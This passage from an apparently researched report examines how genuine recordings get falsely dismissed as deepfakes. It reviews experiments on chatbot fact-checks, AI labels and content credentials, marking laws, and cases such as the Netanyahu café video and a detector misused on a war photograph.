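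### When a chatbot does the checking

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of waiting for a fact-checker. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to check something on X between February and September 2025. The experiments on such checks use news headlines, not recordings, but they show how people respond to a machine's verdict on something true.

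The early results were poor. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only 3 of the true ones, calling 4 false and remaining unsure about the other 13. Its verdicts did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks improved it by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by almost 13 points.

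Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people still follow their mistakes. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each one with a chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers had given one chatbot left-leaning sources and opinions and another right-leaning ones. They ran two studies, assigning the chatbots in the first and letting participants choose in the second.

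| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbots confirmed between 80% and 91% of the true headlines. Even if every miss had been a flat "false", average trust in true headlines would have risen by more than half a point, so the checks helped overall, as the probability calculations suggested they would. But a wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrong verdicts also shifted trust at least twice as much when they discredited a true headline as when they endorsed a false one. That pattern would favor someone trying to discredit a genuine recording, but it could arise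 simply because people trusted true headlines more at the start, so their trust had further to fall.

There are other reasons for caution. The chatbots' verdicts were consistent, so the same few headlines probably account for most of the wrong ones, and those headlines may be unusual. Every participant had to talk to the chatbot before rating a headline again, which may have prompted some to change their answer.

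When the chatbot called a true headline "unverifiable", trust fell by 0.63 in the first study and rose by 0.19 in the second. An inconclusive answer can therefore reduce trust in genuine material, but it does not always do so.

He and colleagues found that political slant mattered surprisingly little. Trust in a true headline rose somewhat less when a chatbot that people saw as politically distant confirmed news from the other side, but there was no such pattern for false headlines. This is encouraging for anyone trying to correct a politician's denial among the politician's own supporters. *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (LSE USAPP blog, 2025) also reports an encouraging result. In its experiment, 1,450 Republicans saw invented posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and it concludes that AI fact-checks may be the best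 way to make Republicans engage less with such posts. However, people who engage less with a post may still believe it.

### A false check on a genuine video

The chatbots' errors were accidental, but *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested a deliberate one. The researchers showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine, little-watched video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, speaking about the European Green Deal. Some participants then read an invented fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake made by the climate lobby to hide the truth. Others read their fact-check three days later, and a control group read none.

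Both versions made the video less credible by about the same amount, and the effect was still there after three days. People who saw the fact-check three days late rated the video lower still. Support for the Green Deal did not change. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the false fact-check did more harm among people who thought climate change was urgent, perhaps because they cared more about getting the facts right.

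The result for the deepfake label is somewhat uncertain. People who read the label rated the video significantly lower than did two of the three groups that had not yet seen a fact-check, but not significantly lower than the third. Two of those three groups also differed significantly from each other, although they had seen exactly the same thing, so random assignment may not have balanced the groups well.

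Participants' trust in the genuine video fell even though they gave the invented fact-checks an average credibility rating of about 3.6 out of 7, slightly below the middle of the scale. They found the deepfake version less believable than the milder one.

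## What happens to genuine recordings that carry no label or credential?

Few people who see a disputed recording also see a fact-check of it. Most come across it in a feed where some items carry a mark, such as an "AI-generated" label or a content credential, and this one has none. How they should interpret the missing mark depends on which items usually get marked. If platforms label fakes, a missing label is weak evidence that a recording is genuine, and anyone who falsely calls it a deepfake has to explain why it wasn't flagged. But if cameras sign genuine recordings, a missing signature is weak evidence of a fake, which the person in the recording can cite to deny that it is real.

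The earlier example of 1,000 contested clips, 200 of them fake, shows how the two kinds of marking pull against each other:

| Which clips carry marks | Chance that an unmarked clip is fake |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Half of the fakes carry a label | 11% |
| Half of the genuine clips carry a signature | 33% |
| Both of these | 20% |

In the last row the effects cancel out, as they do whenever the share of fakes with labels equals the share of genuine clips with signatures. An unmarked genuine clip therefore gains credibility only when the first share is larger than the second. Real viewers may not draw these inferences, or may draw much stronger ones.

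### When platforms label fakes

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, written for people who design such labels, raised the question early on of whether labelling some AI media would have an "implied un-manipulated effect" on the rest. The idea came from research in which warnings on some false news headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines without a warning.

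Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, tested this with pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts. Six contained AI-made or AI-altered images that had circulated on social media, and six news photographs of real events. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, the researchers picked three of the six AI images at random and labelled them either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". After each post, participants said whether the event in the picture had taken place.

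The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations, and both wordings worked equally well. Seeing labels on some images also raised the perceived authenticity of the unlabelled ones by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. This rise was significant for genuine photographs, but smaller and not significant for AI images. The difference between the two rises was itself not significant, and the study was too small to settle whether it is real. If it is, that is good news, because otherwise labels would also lend credibility to every fake that a platform missed.

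The spillover to unlabeled recordings would help someone trying to show that a recording is genuine, but only by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. In Grohmann and colleagues' experiment, the gap in suspicion between a deepfake claim and an apology was about one point. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a missing label is unlikely to outweigh a denial.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same spillover in a much larger sample. In two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content look more authentic. Respondents also believed labelled posts less and were less willing to share them, even when the claims were true.

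That second finding matters here because some genuine recordings will also carry AI labels, after a small retouch or a reversal attack. Suppose a label harms a genuine photograph as much as it harmed the AI images in the German study. That harm was about five times the spillover, so labelling would leave genuine photographs better off on average only if platforms mislabelled fewer than about one in six. Platforms can probably manage that for ordinary photographs, but somebody whose genuine footage of a beating got the label would still be worse off.

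People also seem to take the labels as judgments of whether a post is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge news posts, most of them taken from fact-checking sites. Each post made a true or false claim and came with either a real photograph or an AI image.

Labels slightly increased how often people rejected false claims illustrated with AI images, from 82% to 85%. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. For example, people would be more likely to believe an old riot photograph reposted as yesterday's, because it would have no label. Labels made no measurable difference to belief in true claims illustrated with real photographs, the category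 that most genuine recordings fall into. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They kept relying on labels even when the researchers had deliberately put some on the wrong images.

This may not contradict the German result, since an effect that small is easy to miss. The two studies also measured different judgments, one about whether an event had happened and the other about whether a claim was true.

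Labels at least single out particular items, unlike general warnings. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies of deepfake videos in which warnings made people more sceptical whether or not the video was fake. People who falsely claim that a genuine recording is fake rely on this kind of general scepticism.

### When cameras sign genuine recordings

The evidence on signing is thinner, and the experiment closest to the question dates from 2023. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation Twitter feed and asked them to rate their trust in each picture or video from 1 to 5. Participants then saw the same feed with a small icon on every item that opened a record of its origin and edits. About half the participants saw some records described as "incomplete"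 or "invalid".

People trusted one genuine news photograph 0.48 points less when its record was incomplete than when its record was ordinary. They trusted another 1.13 points less when its record was invalid. Both photographs accompanied true claims, so the warnings reduced trust in accurate content. An invalid record can indicate tampering, but an incomplete one often has an innocent cause.

Feng and colleagues think participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the image. One participant liked the colour change because it showed "there could be a problem with the image", although the change concerned only the record. They warn that a malicious person could exploit this confusion by deliberately damaging records.

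People also seemed to judge the marks by comparison. They trusted an item with an ordinary record 0.08 points more in a feed that contained flawed records than the same item in a feed where every record was in order, though this difference is very small.

The experiment didn't include items with no record, so it can't show how people treat an ordinary unsigned clip. "Incomplete" is a visible warning, while most platforms show nothing when a credential is missing.

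A newer and larger experiment has a similar gap. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024 for *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*. Participants saw previews of news articles whose photographs had no credential, the credentials logo alone, the logo with details of the source, or a full panel that also described the checks and edits. The full panel raised the credibility of the photographs by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, while the logo alone raised it by 0.09. The full panel also raised trust in the news outlet by half a point, and by slightly more for outlets that people had trusted less beforehand.

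These figures measure what a credential adds to a photograph, but not whether unsigned photographs lose credibility once people get used to signed ones. When two pictures are set against each other, though, a gain for the signed one may be enough to put the unsigned one at a disadvantage. Suppose a waiter's unsigned phone picture shows a minister dining with a contractor, and the minister's office publishes a signed photograph of the minister at a charity event that evening. If the Norwegian team's result carries over, the office's picture starts with an advantage even though it doesn't disprove the waiter's, since the charity event could have ended before the dinner began.

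The size of the advantage in practice is uncertain, because participants read mostly neutral business news with the panel prominently displayed. No published experiment seems to have shown people a genuine unsigned recording among signed ones, along with a denial based on the missing signature.

Genuine photographs already face a good deal of suspicion, even without any credentials to compare them with. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California with either the news agency's original photograph or a closely matched AI image. Each image appeared with or without a line saying where it came from. The researchers then asked participants whether the image was AI-generated.

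| Picture | Said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, agency and photographer credited | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled as AI | 51.6% |

People were close to guessing, and they suspected the uncredited real photograph about as often as the unlabelled fake. A printed credit, the nearest everyday equivalent of a credential, reduced the share who wrongly suspected the real photograph by only about four points. With roughly 700 people in each group, chance could explain a gap of that size. The question allowed only "yes" or "no", so some of the "yes" answers may have been guesses by people who had never wondered whether the photograph was fake until they were asked.

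People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues take this as evidence that beliefs drive behaviour, but the study did not randomly assign beliefs, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its photographs. When the researchers tried to isolate the belief's effect, they found evidence that it lowered the outlet's perceived quality, but their estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to be useful. Either way, nearly half the audience may be ready to agree with someone who calls a genuine photograph AI-made.

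### Who cannot sign

According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the first consumer camera to attach content credentials was a Leica model released in October 2023. Earlier recordings were not signed at capture, including most of the old tapes that might embarrass someone now in office. Neither were later recordings made on the great majority of phones. Even when a phone does attach credentials, uploading the clip usually removes them. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a credential as evidence when present and "silent when absent". That is the right rule, but the experiments give little reason to expect viewers to follow it.

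The fullest statement of the worry is WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025), which argues that a large share of media will never carry a verifiable record, so the internet will split into media with provenance and media without it. WITNESS doesn't oppose provenance. Its *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) describes work with the Guardian Project on ProofMode, a tool meant to help people who film abuses share footage that others can trust.

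WITNESS gives practical and political reasons why some content will carry no credential. People can generate images with open-source tools that ignore the rules, some software can't support the C2PA standard because users can modify the software, and there is a vast amount of older material. Some people will also have good reason not to sign their recordings, because a government might use the provenance records to find whoever was filming, for example through device identifiers, or pass a law requiring personal details in them.

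The prediction is that audiences will trust one journalist's picture and not another's because only one of them had the right equipment. A court might dismiss evidence of abuse because it lacks cryptographic metadata, and people who criticise the powerful might have to choose between visibility and safety. In each case the person the recording implicates would benefit, because the footage that is hardest to sign is often what somebody most wants to deny.

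A later WITNESS report, launched in July 2026, covers the second danger, that the signature exposes the witness. Its announcement, *Trustworthy by Design*, says the report works through seven scenarios in which credentials could reveal identities, build profiles of people's behaviour or assist surveillance. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells one of them. A filmmaker installs editing software that supports credentials because her foreign distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country, and by default the program attaches her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off only in an advanced settings panel she has never opened.

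These are scenarios, and WITNESS's announcement includes no actual case of a credential exposing somebody. They show why a missing signature is poor evidence against the people most likely to film an abuse, because stripping the record for self-protection produces the same file as stripping it to hide a fake.

### Can the divide be narrowed?

A signature doesn't have to name anybody. WITNESS says that provenance should record how a recording was made, not who made it. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes ways to sign under a pseudonym or with full anonymity. In one example, a photographer documenting human rights abuses wants to show that a picture comes from an agency such as Reuters. The agency wants to be unable to tell which of its photographers took it, so that no government can force it to reveal the name. This would suit an agency photographer, but a bystander has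 no affiliation to show.

A bystander could send the clip to a newsroom, which could check and sign it. Young and colleagues note that a signer can add provenance to existing media, along with claims about where it came from. The witness stays anonymous while the public sees a name it recognises. But the credential then depends on the newsroom's account of what happened before it received the file, so the denier can go back to the older tactic of attacking the outlet.

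Better phones would let more people sign their recordings. C2PA now grades how well a device protects its signing, so a less secure phone could still sign, with a weaker guarantee. The strongest protection has so far come to new and expensive models, so for some years access to it will depend partly on income.

If a platform strips the credential from a witness's recording, the witness might recover it through a watermark, as explained earlier, but only if somebody keeps a store of credentials. Young and colleagues leave open whether there should be one central store or many separate ones. The choice matters to witnesses because a central store of records from people's phones would be an obvious target for a government looking for whoever filmed its police.

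The easiest way to protect genuine recordings that carry no credential is to change what viewers see. Young and colleagues want the industry to agree on displays that keep people from discrediting legitimate media that lacks provenance information. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that a platform should display nothing about an unsigned clip, because a word like "incomplete" lowered trust in a genuine photograph by half a point. They also suggest leaving colour out of early designs.

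Their participants wanted the opposite. Several asked for a traffic-light system, and one wanted "incomplete credentials" changed to something "more condemning". These changes would probably make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

Ferrara accepts part of the divide as necessary for having any reliable material. He would start with official announcements, widely seen news, election information and evidence, and leave the rest of the internet noisy. This is sensible for stopping fakes of official statements, but it helps less with damaging clips that outsiders film. Evidence is on his list, but people can only recognize a phone video as evidence after someone has filmed it.

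Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that in earlier research on headlines, adding a "Verified" label to some headlines removed the extra believability that warnings had given to unmarked ones. They mention this as a possible remedy, because it would stop labels from making missed fakes more believable. But using both systems at once would also remove the small benefit that labelling fakes had given to unsigned genuine recordings, much as the two kinds of marking cancel out in the table of contested clips.

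### What the law requires

Laws will influence which kind of marking becomes common first. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, postponed only a few of the article's duties. The most relevant here is the requirement that companies put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. The article also requires disclosure of deepfakes. Nobody has to mark material generated before 2 August, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* also reports that the European Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary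 code of practice on marking.

The European rules favour labelling fakes, since they don't require anyone to sign a genuine recording. If a politician claims that a clip was made with AI, a journalist can now ask why it carries no mark. The politician can reply that the forger used an open-source generator or made the clip before August.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, also require visible labels and hidden metadata on AI content. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that the rules penalise people who remove the labels and people who label human-made content as AI-generated. The second penalty is unusual because it protects genuine recordings, at least in principle, from false labels that would support a denial.

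California goes further and also covers genuine media. Its AI Transparency Act originally dealt with AI output, but Assembly Bill 853, enacted in October 2025, added duties for platforms and for makers of cameras and phones.

| Rule | AI output | Genuine recordings | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Generators must mark it, and users of AI must disclose deepfakes | No duty to sign | August 2026, or December 2026 for marks from older generators |
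| China's labelling rules | Visible and hidden labels | Penalties for labelling them as AI | September 2025 |
| California, large AI providers | Hidden marks and a free detection tool | No duty to sign | August 2026 |
| California, large platforms | Must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | The same | January 2027 |
| California, new cameras and phones | No separate duty | Must embed a hidden record by default | January 2028 |

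The duty on platforms addresses one of the main reasons witnesses' recordings lose their credentials, though it helps only recordings that had them to begin with. The duty on camera makers covers the device's maker, model and time of recording, but not the owner's name, which is close to what WITNESS recommends. Users will be able to turn the record off.

If the California rules work as intended, more leaked phone videos will eventually carry signatures, which will make them much harder to deny falsely. A missing signature will also become a better argument for denying unsigned videos. The camera rule covers only devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028, so a witness who films a minister in 2030 on a phone bought in 2026 may still have only an unsigned video.

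## When have checks vindicated a genuine recording?

A witness whose phone didn't digitally sign a video can still refute a minister who calls it fake, if other evidence shows that the video is genuine. Fact-checkers have found such evidence in several disputes since 2023, and they rarely relied on a detector's score alone. How long they took and what consequences the denier faced also matter, because both affect whether a false denial is worth making.

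### An object thrown from a White House window

On 1 September 2025, a video appeared on Instagram of somebody throwing a black bag out of an upstairs White House window. According to the trade publication Facilities Dive, the press office told reporters the next day that a contractor had been doing regular maintenance while the president was away.

Later that day President Trump said the video had "got to be fake". He said the windows were sealed and bulletproof and weighed about 600 pounds each. Michelle Obama had complained in 2015 that the White House windows didn't open, so his claim wasn't absurd. A reporter then showed Trump the clip on a phone, and he blamed AI again.

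Newsday (2025) reported that Hany Farid had reviewed the video. He found no watermark, which is only weak evidence that the video is genuine. He also found that the shadows, including the falling bag's, were physically consistent, that the flags moved naturally, and that the building looked right. The best evidence came from Trump's own staff, whose explanation makes sense only if somebody did throw things out of the window.

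That evidence was public hours before the denial, so the check took no time. Bennett (2025), in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*, reported the contradiction the same day, and the White House didn't answer Newsday's question about it. Trump seems to have suffered nothing worse than a day of awkward headlines. He even told the reporters, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." In the earlier calculation of when a lie benefits the liar, this is the case where exposure is nearly certain but the penalty is close to zero.

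### Two recordings of a Tamil Nadu minister

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led India's ruling party, the BJP, in the state of Tamil Nadu, released two audio clips. He attributed them to the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan of the rival DMK party. In the first, a noisy 26-second clip, the speaker accuses people in the minister's party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. In the second, a much clearer 56-second clip, the speaker disparages the DMK and praises the BJP.

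Thiaga Rajan called the first clip "fabricated" and "machine-generated", and pointed out that AI had recently imitated the singers Drake and The Weeknd. He published his own analysis, citing distortions in the sound as signs of a deepfake. South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023) reported that he blamed a "blackmail gang" a day after the second clip came out.

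For Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), journalists sent both clips to the rapid response team that WITNESS runs. Three groups of analysts examined them independently:

| Analysts | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive because of the noise | Authentic (its detector was 87% confident) |
| University of Naples Federico II | Matched the minister's voice at first, then drifted away, perhaps because of the noise | Authentic throughout |
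| Reality Defender, a detection company | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The Naples researchers collected 50 minutes of clean speech by Thiaga Rajan from three speeches on YouTube and measured how far the voice in each clip was from his voice in those speeches. A clip below a set distance passes as the same speaker. DeepMedia relied partly on the argument that no text-to-speech system of the time could easily produce English in that southern Indian accent at that quality. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker every year as the software improves.

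The checks vindicated the second clip but left the first one open. This helped the minister, because the first clip contained the accusation of corruption and was the one he had analysed himself. Someone facing several recordings can refuse to accept any of them as genuine and focus on disputing the noisiest.

Rest of World published the results more than a month after the clips came out. By then Thiaga Rajan was no longer finance minister, so the checks can't have caused him to lose the post, and Rest of World doesn't say that the clips did. A politician can also face consequences without any forensic finding. The Quint describes an Indian candidate named Rawat who withdrew his nomination over a video while still complaining that it was "doctored".

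### A Georgian priest's phone call

Dorote Kurashvili, an archimandrite (a senior monk in the Orthodox Church), publicly backed the daily protests against Georgia's government. In a leaked phone call, a speaker, supposedly Kurashvili, withdrew that support. Fact-checkers brought the call to the WITNESS team in 2025. Wojciak and anlen (2025), who work on the team's cases, write in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that the fact-checkers wanted to know whether AI had made the audio, whether it was authentic, and whether the speaker was really Kurashvili (spelled Yurashvili in their article).

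The last question is separate because a detector that finds no trace of AI can't rule out a human impersonator. Another Georgian call raised the same problem. The election monitoring mission of the OSCE, a European security organisation, confirmed that it had received the call, but Giorgi Taktakishvili, the supposed caller, denied making it. Myth Detector's fact-checkers considered both an AI voice and an impostor, and consulted four specialised organisations about the two possibilities.

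To check Kurashvili's call, the analysts needed to compare the voice with known samples of his, which shouldn't have been hard to find, since he had given sermons and interviews. Wojciak and anlen don't report what the analysts concluded, how long they took, or whether Kurashvili denied the call, so it can't be counted as a vindication. His behaviour is some indirect evidence. OC Media's *Georgian Patriarchate suspends priest critical of government and Church figures* describes him as a frequent presence at the protests, so if he did withdraw his support, he didn't do so for long, though he could still have said the words.

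The Church removed him as head priest in October 2025 and later suspended him, after he had repeatedly criticised senior clergy, though apparently not because of the call. The roles were reversed in another dispute about a recording. An opposition-leaning television channel had broadcast what it called leaked audio of clergy criticising him at a meeting, and Civil Georgia's *Archimandrite Critical of Ruling Party, Senior Clergy Removed from Head Priest Role* quotes him complaining that they denied it.

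### What settles a case

WITNESS set up the team in March 2023 because fact-checkers and human rights groups had little access to reliable detection. When someone sends in a suspicious file, the team passes it to specialists in universities and companies, usually to more than one group. In its pilot year, the team drew on about 40 experts, according to GIJN.

WITNESS (2026), in a submission to Meta's Oversight Board on AI in elections, reported that about a third of the cases it received were genuine recordings that somebody had falsely called AI-made. Some of those false claims came from politicians and others from confused members of the public. The figure shows that analysts quite often confirm a disputed recording is genuine, but not how common false denials are in general, because people send WITNESS only the cases they can't resolve themselves. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard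 for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of cases gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor file quality or unsuitable training data for the detectors.

First, a better copy helps. The team received an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which former Bolivian president Evo Morales planned to disrupt an election as a recording of the audio playing on another device. A clip of a strike on a Tehran street was a recording of a security monitor. Copies like these lose metadata and forensic traces. Many detectors also analyse faces, so they were poorly suited to the Tehran clip, which showed an explosion.

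The Morales recording still turned out to be genuine. A native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm it by identifying speech rhythms and grammatical features. But such local knowledge is scarce. In cases involving Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, the analysts said the detectors lacked training data, and in several cases the experts didn't know the language or the context either. They then had to rely on the tools and couldn't tell when the tools were wrong.

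The archimandrite's call required voice comparison, but a good AI clone would also match a person's known speech, at least roughly. Experts can therefore compare a disputed clip with a clone as well. When a recording circulated in which the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure supposedly talked about his influence over the media, one group of experts made an AI clone of his voice and compared it with the recording. If a clip is closer to the person's real speech than to the clone, that is evidence against AI. Wojciak and anlen found the method very useful, but it takes advanced skills and enough genuine speech, which may not exist for a little-known official.

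Experts also have to explain what the tools find. When the team analysed a video presented as evidence against Georgian protesters, it was flagged as AI because it had blurred sections and a red circle drawn around a detail. The experts explained that these were ordinary edits. Without that explanation, anyone who wanted to dismiss the video could have used a screenshot of the flag.

Proving a recording authentic is harder than exposing a fake, as with the Ghanaian candidate's speech. Wojciak and anlen add that it takes several kinds of evidence and knowledge of the place. But the hard cases are mostly those in which analysts have only the file. When a recording shows a real place, they can visit it, find pictures of it or ask who else was there.

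### A prime minister who had to prove he was alive

In March 2026, during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, rumours spread that Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, was dead. After he gave a press conference on 12 March, somebody posted a screenshot in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers, and people concluded that the video had been made with AI to hide his death. Strangers were calling the recording fake, while Netanyahu himself was trying to show that it was real.

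Fact-checkers took about a day to refute the claim that a press conference video showed Netanyahu with six fingers. *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* (Tuquero, 2026) appeared on 13 March. Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, checked the full video from Israel's Government Press Office and found five fingers on each hand and a shadow on the side of his palm. Other fact-checkers attributed the illusion to the natural bulge of the palm, but the difference hardly matters because anyone could count the fingers in the full video.

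On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Viewers objected that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Two days later, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) described several checks. The café had posted its own pictures of the visit. Its beams and shelves matched those in a video its designers had published in September 2025. Researchers at Northwestern University read the date on the screen as 2026. Their analysis of whether AI had made the videos gave mixed results, while GetReal Security, which Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the café video.

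The Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM sent the same video to the WITNESS team. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, reported on 20 March that three groups of experts had found no significant evidence of manipulation and judged the video very likely authentic. Some of their tools had flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the blurred background and smooth skin came from a phone's portrait mode.

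The forensic verdict came five days after the video, but the most persuasive evidence was available sooner. Doubters can check the café's pictures, the beams and the date on the screen without special software. A forger would also have had to get all of these details right or persuade the café to take part.

Nobody seems to have faced consequences for the false claims. Many came from anonymous accounts with no office or reputation to lose. X's chatbot Grok also labeled the café video a deepfake, and users attached notes to genuine footage that described it as fake.

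A similar case arose earlier, in May 2023, when people believed that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, who leads Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, might be dead and suspected that a recording posted on his Twitter account was AI-made. According to Rest of World, an analysis arranged by WITNESS found the recording very likely authentic.

### Being right and being believed

Netanyahu was right, and the checks confirmed it, but he kept posting videos. One from 16 March showed him outdoors with members of the public, and viewers noticed that a ring seemed to vanish from his finger. In another, on 17 March, he told the American ambassador, "Yes, I'm alive," and held up his hands again.

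Tal Hagin, an analyst of information warfare, told BOOM that people start with a conclusion and then look for evidence to fit it. When shown that one piece is wrong, they move on to the next without rethinking the conclusion. A correct check may therefore not end a dispute. Once a fact-checker has settled the question about the fingers, people can raise the coffee and then the ring. Finding an oddity in a compressed video takes seconds, while explaining it may take days.

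It is harder to say how many people were unpersuaded. Tuquero cites a count of 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that includes posts quoting the phrase to mock or correct it. Chowdhury's conclusion that the verdict "did not matter" rests on what people were posting, and people who accept a correction rarely post about it. Neither account includes a survey. The experiments described earlier suggest that a check does persuade many ordinary viewers, even if not those arguing in the comments.

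A correct check is useful even when the public disagrees with it. An editor deciding whether to publish, or a human rights group documenting an attack, can act on a finding of "very likely authentic". This leaves less room for plausible deniability with them than on X. Some room remains, because even the three groups that examined the café video said only that it was "very likely" authentic.

Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, told BOOM that some human rights organisations now ask the rapid response team to confirm that their conflict footage is real before anybody disputes it, because they assume that somebody will. An early check means that a denial doesn't go unanswered for days, but it doesn't help when a clip goes viral before anyone has thought of checking it. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, for example, a video surfaced of an earlier encounter between Pretti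 and the authorities, and many commenters insisted that it was AI while journalists were still trying to answer them.

That example comes from a commentary by Poynter (2026), an American journalism institute, which sums up the habit as "deny, invoke AI, move on". It also describes a denial that didn't blame AI. Trump had mixed up Greenland and Iceland several times on video, and the White House press secretary told a reporter that he hadn't. No verification tool can do much about a denial like that, since the footage's authenticity was never in doubt.

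### A president who named no image

In October 2026, protests in France over living costs turned into riots and looting. President Trump blamed Muslim migrants, without evidence. On 21 October, Emmanuel Macron, speaking in Qatar, accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest and said that people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". Boero (2026) took the headline *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées* from this remark. ABC News reported in *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) that Macron didn't specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

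Macron was probably right that some of the images were AI-made. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), cites *Le Monde* on allegedly AI-made pictures of a demonstrator dressed as the Pink Panther and of an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped. It also cites Reuters on real clashes and fires. Genuine footage of people stoning police vehicles drew millions of views. Macron didn't call any particular genuine recording fake, so his claim isn't a false denial like the others.

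But a police chief or looter embarrassed by a genuine video could dismiss it by citing President Macron's warning of scenes that never happened. Fact-checkers can't reach a finding on Macron's claim or show that he is wrong, because there is no file to test. They need an image to run a detector, search for the original or make a comparison with the street where it was supposedly taken.

Trump and Thiaga Rajan at least told people which recordings they meant. Popular AI proposes that officials name the clip, give a method others can repeat, and correct themselves if they are wrong. No law seems to require any of this, and the European rules on AI labels put no duty on a president who says he has seen a fake.

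## When have checking tools helped to discredit a genuine recording?

Macron's warning gave fact-checkers no file to test. Other people have dismissed specific genuine pictures by posting test results that labelled them fake. Some of those results came from detectors or chatbots, and a few seem to have been invented.

### A free detector and a burned body

On 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, the American commentator Ben Shapiro reposted a photograph from official Israeli accounts that Israel said showed the burned body of a baby. People began to say AI had made it. That afternoon Jackson Hinkle, an influencer with more than half a million followers, posted a screenshot from AI or Not, a free detector, labelling the picture AI-generated. The post passed 21 million views before it was removed, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected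 Way* (2023).

The screenshot was real. A 404 Media reporter ran the picture through AI or Not for *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*, and it was again labeled AI-generated. But four other detectors and Hany Farid's software classified it as genuine. Farid relied more on details in the picture. A table leg and a screw had straight lines, which generators of the time usually bent, and the shadows were all consistent with a single light from above. AI or Not had also classified a second photograph of the same body, taken from another angle, as genuine. Nobody knows whether Hinkle tried any other detectors first.

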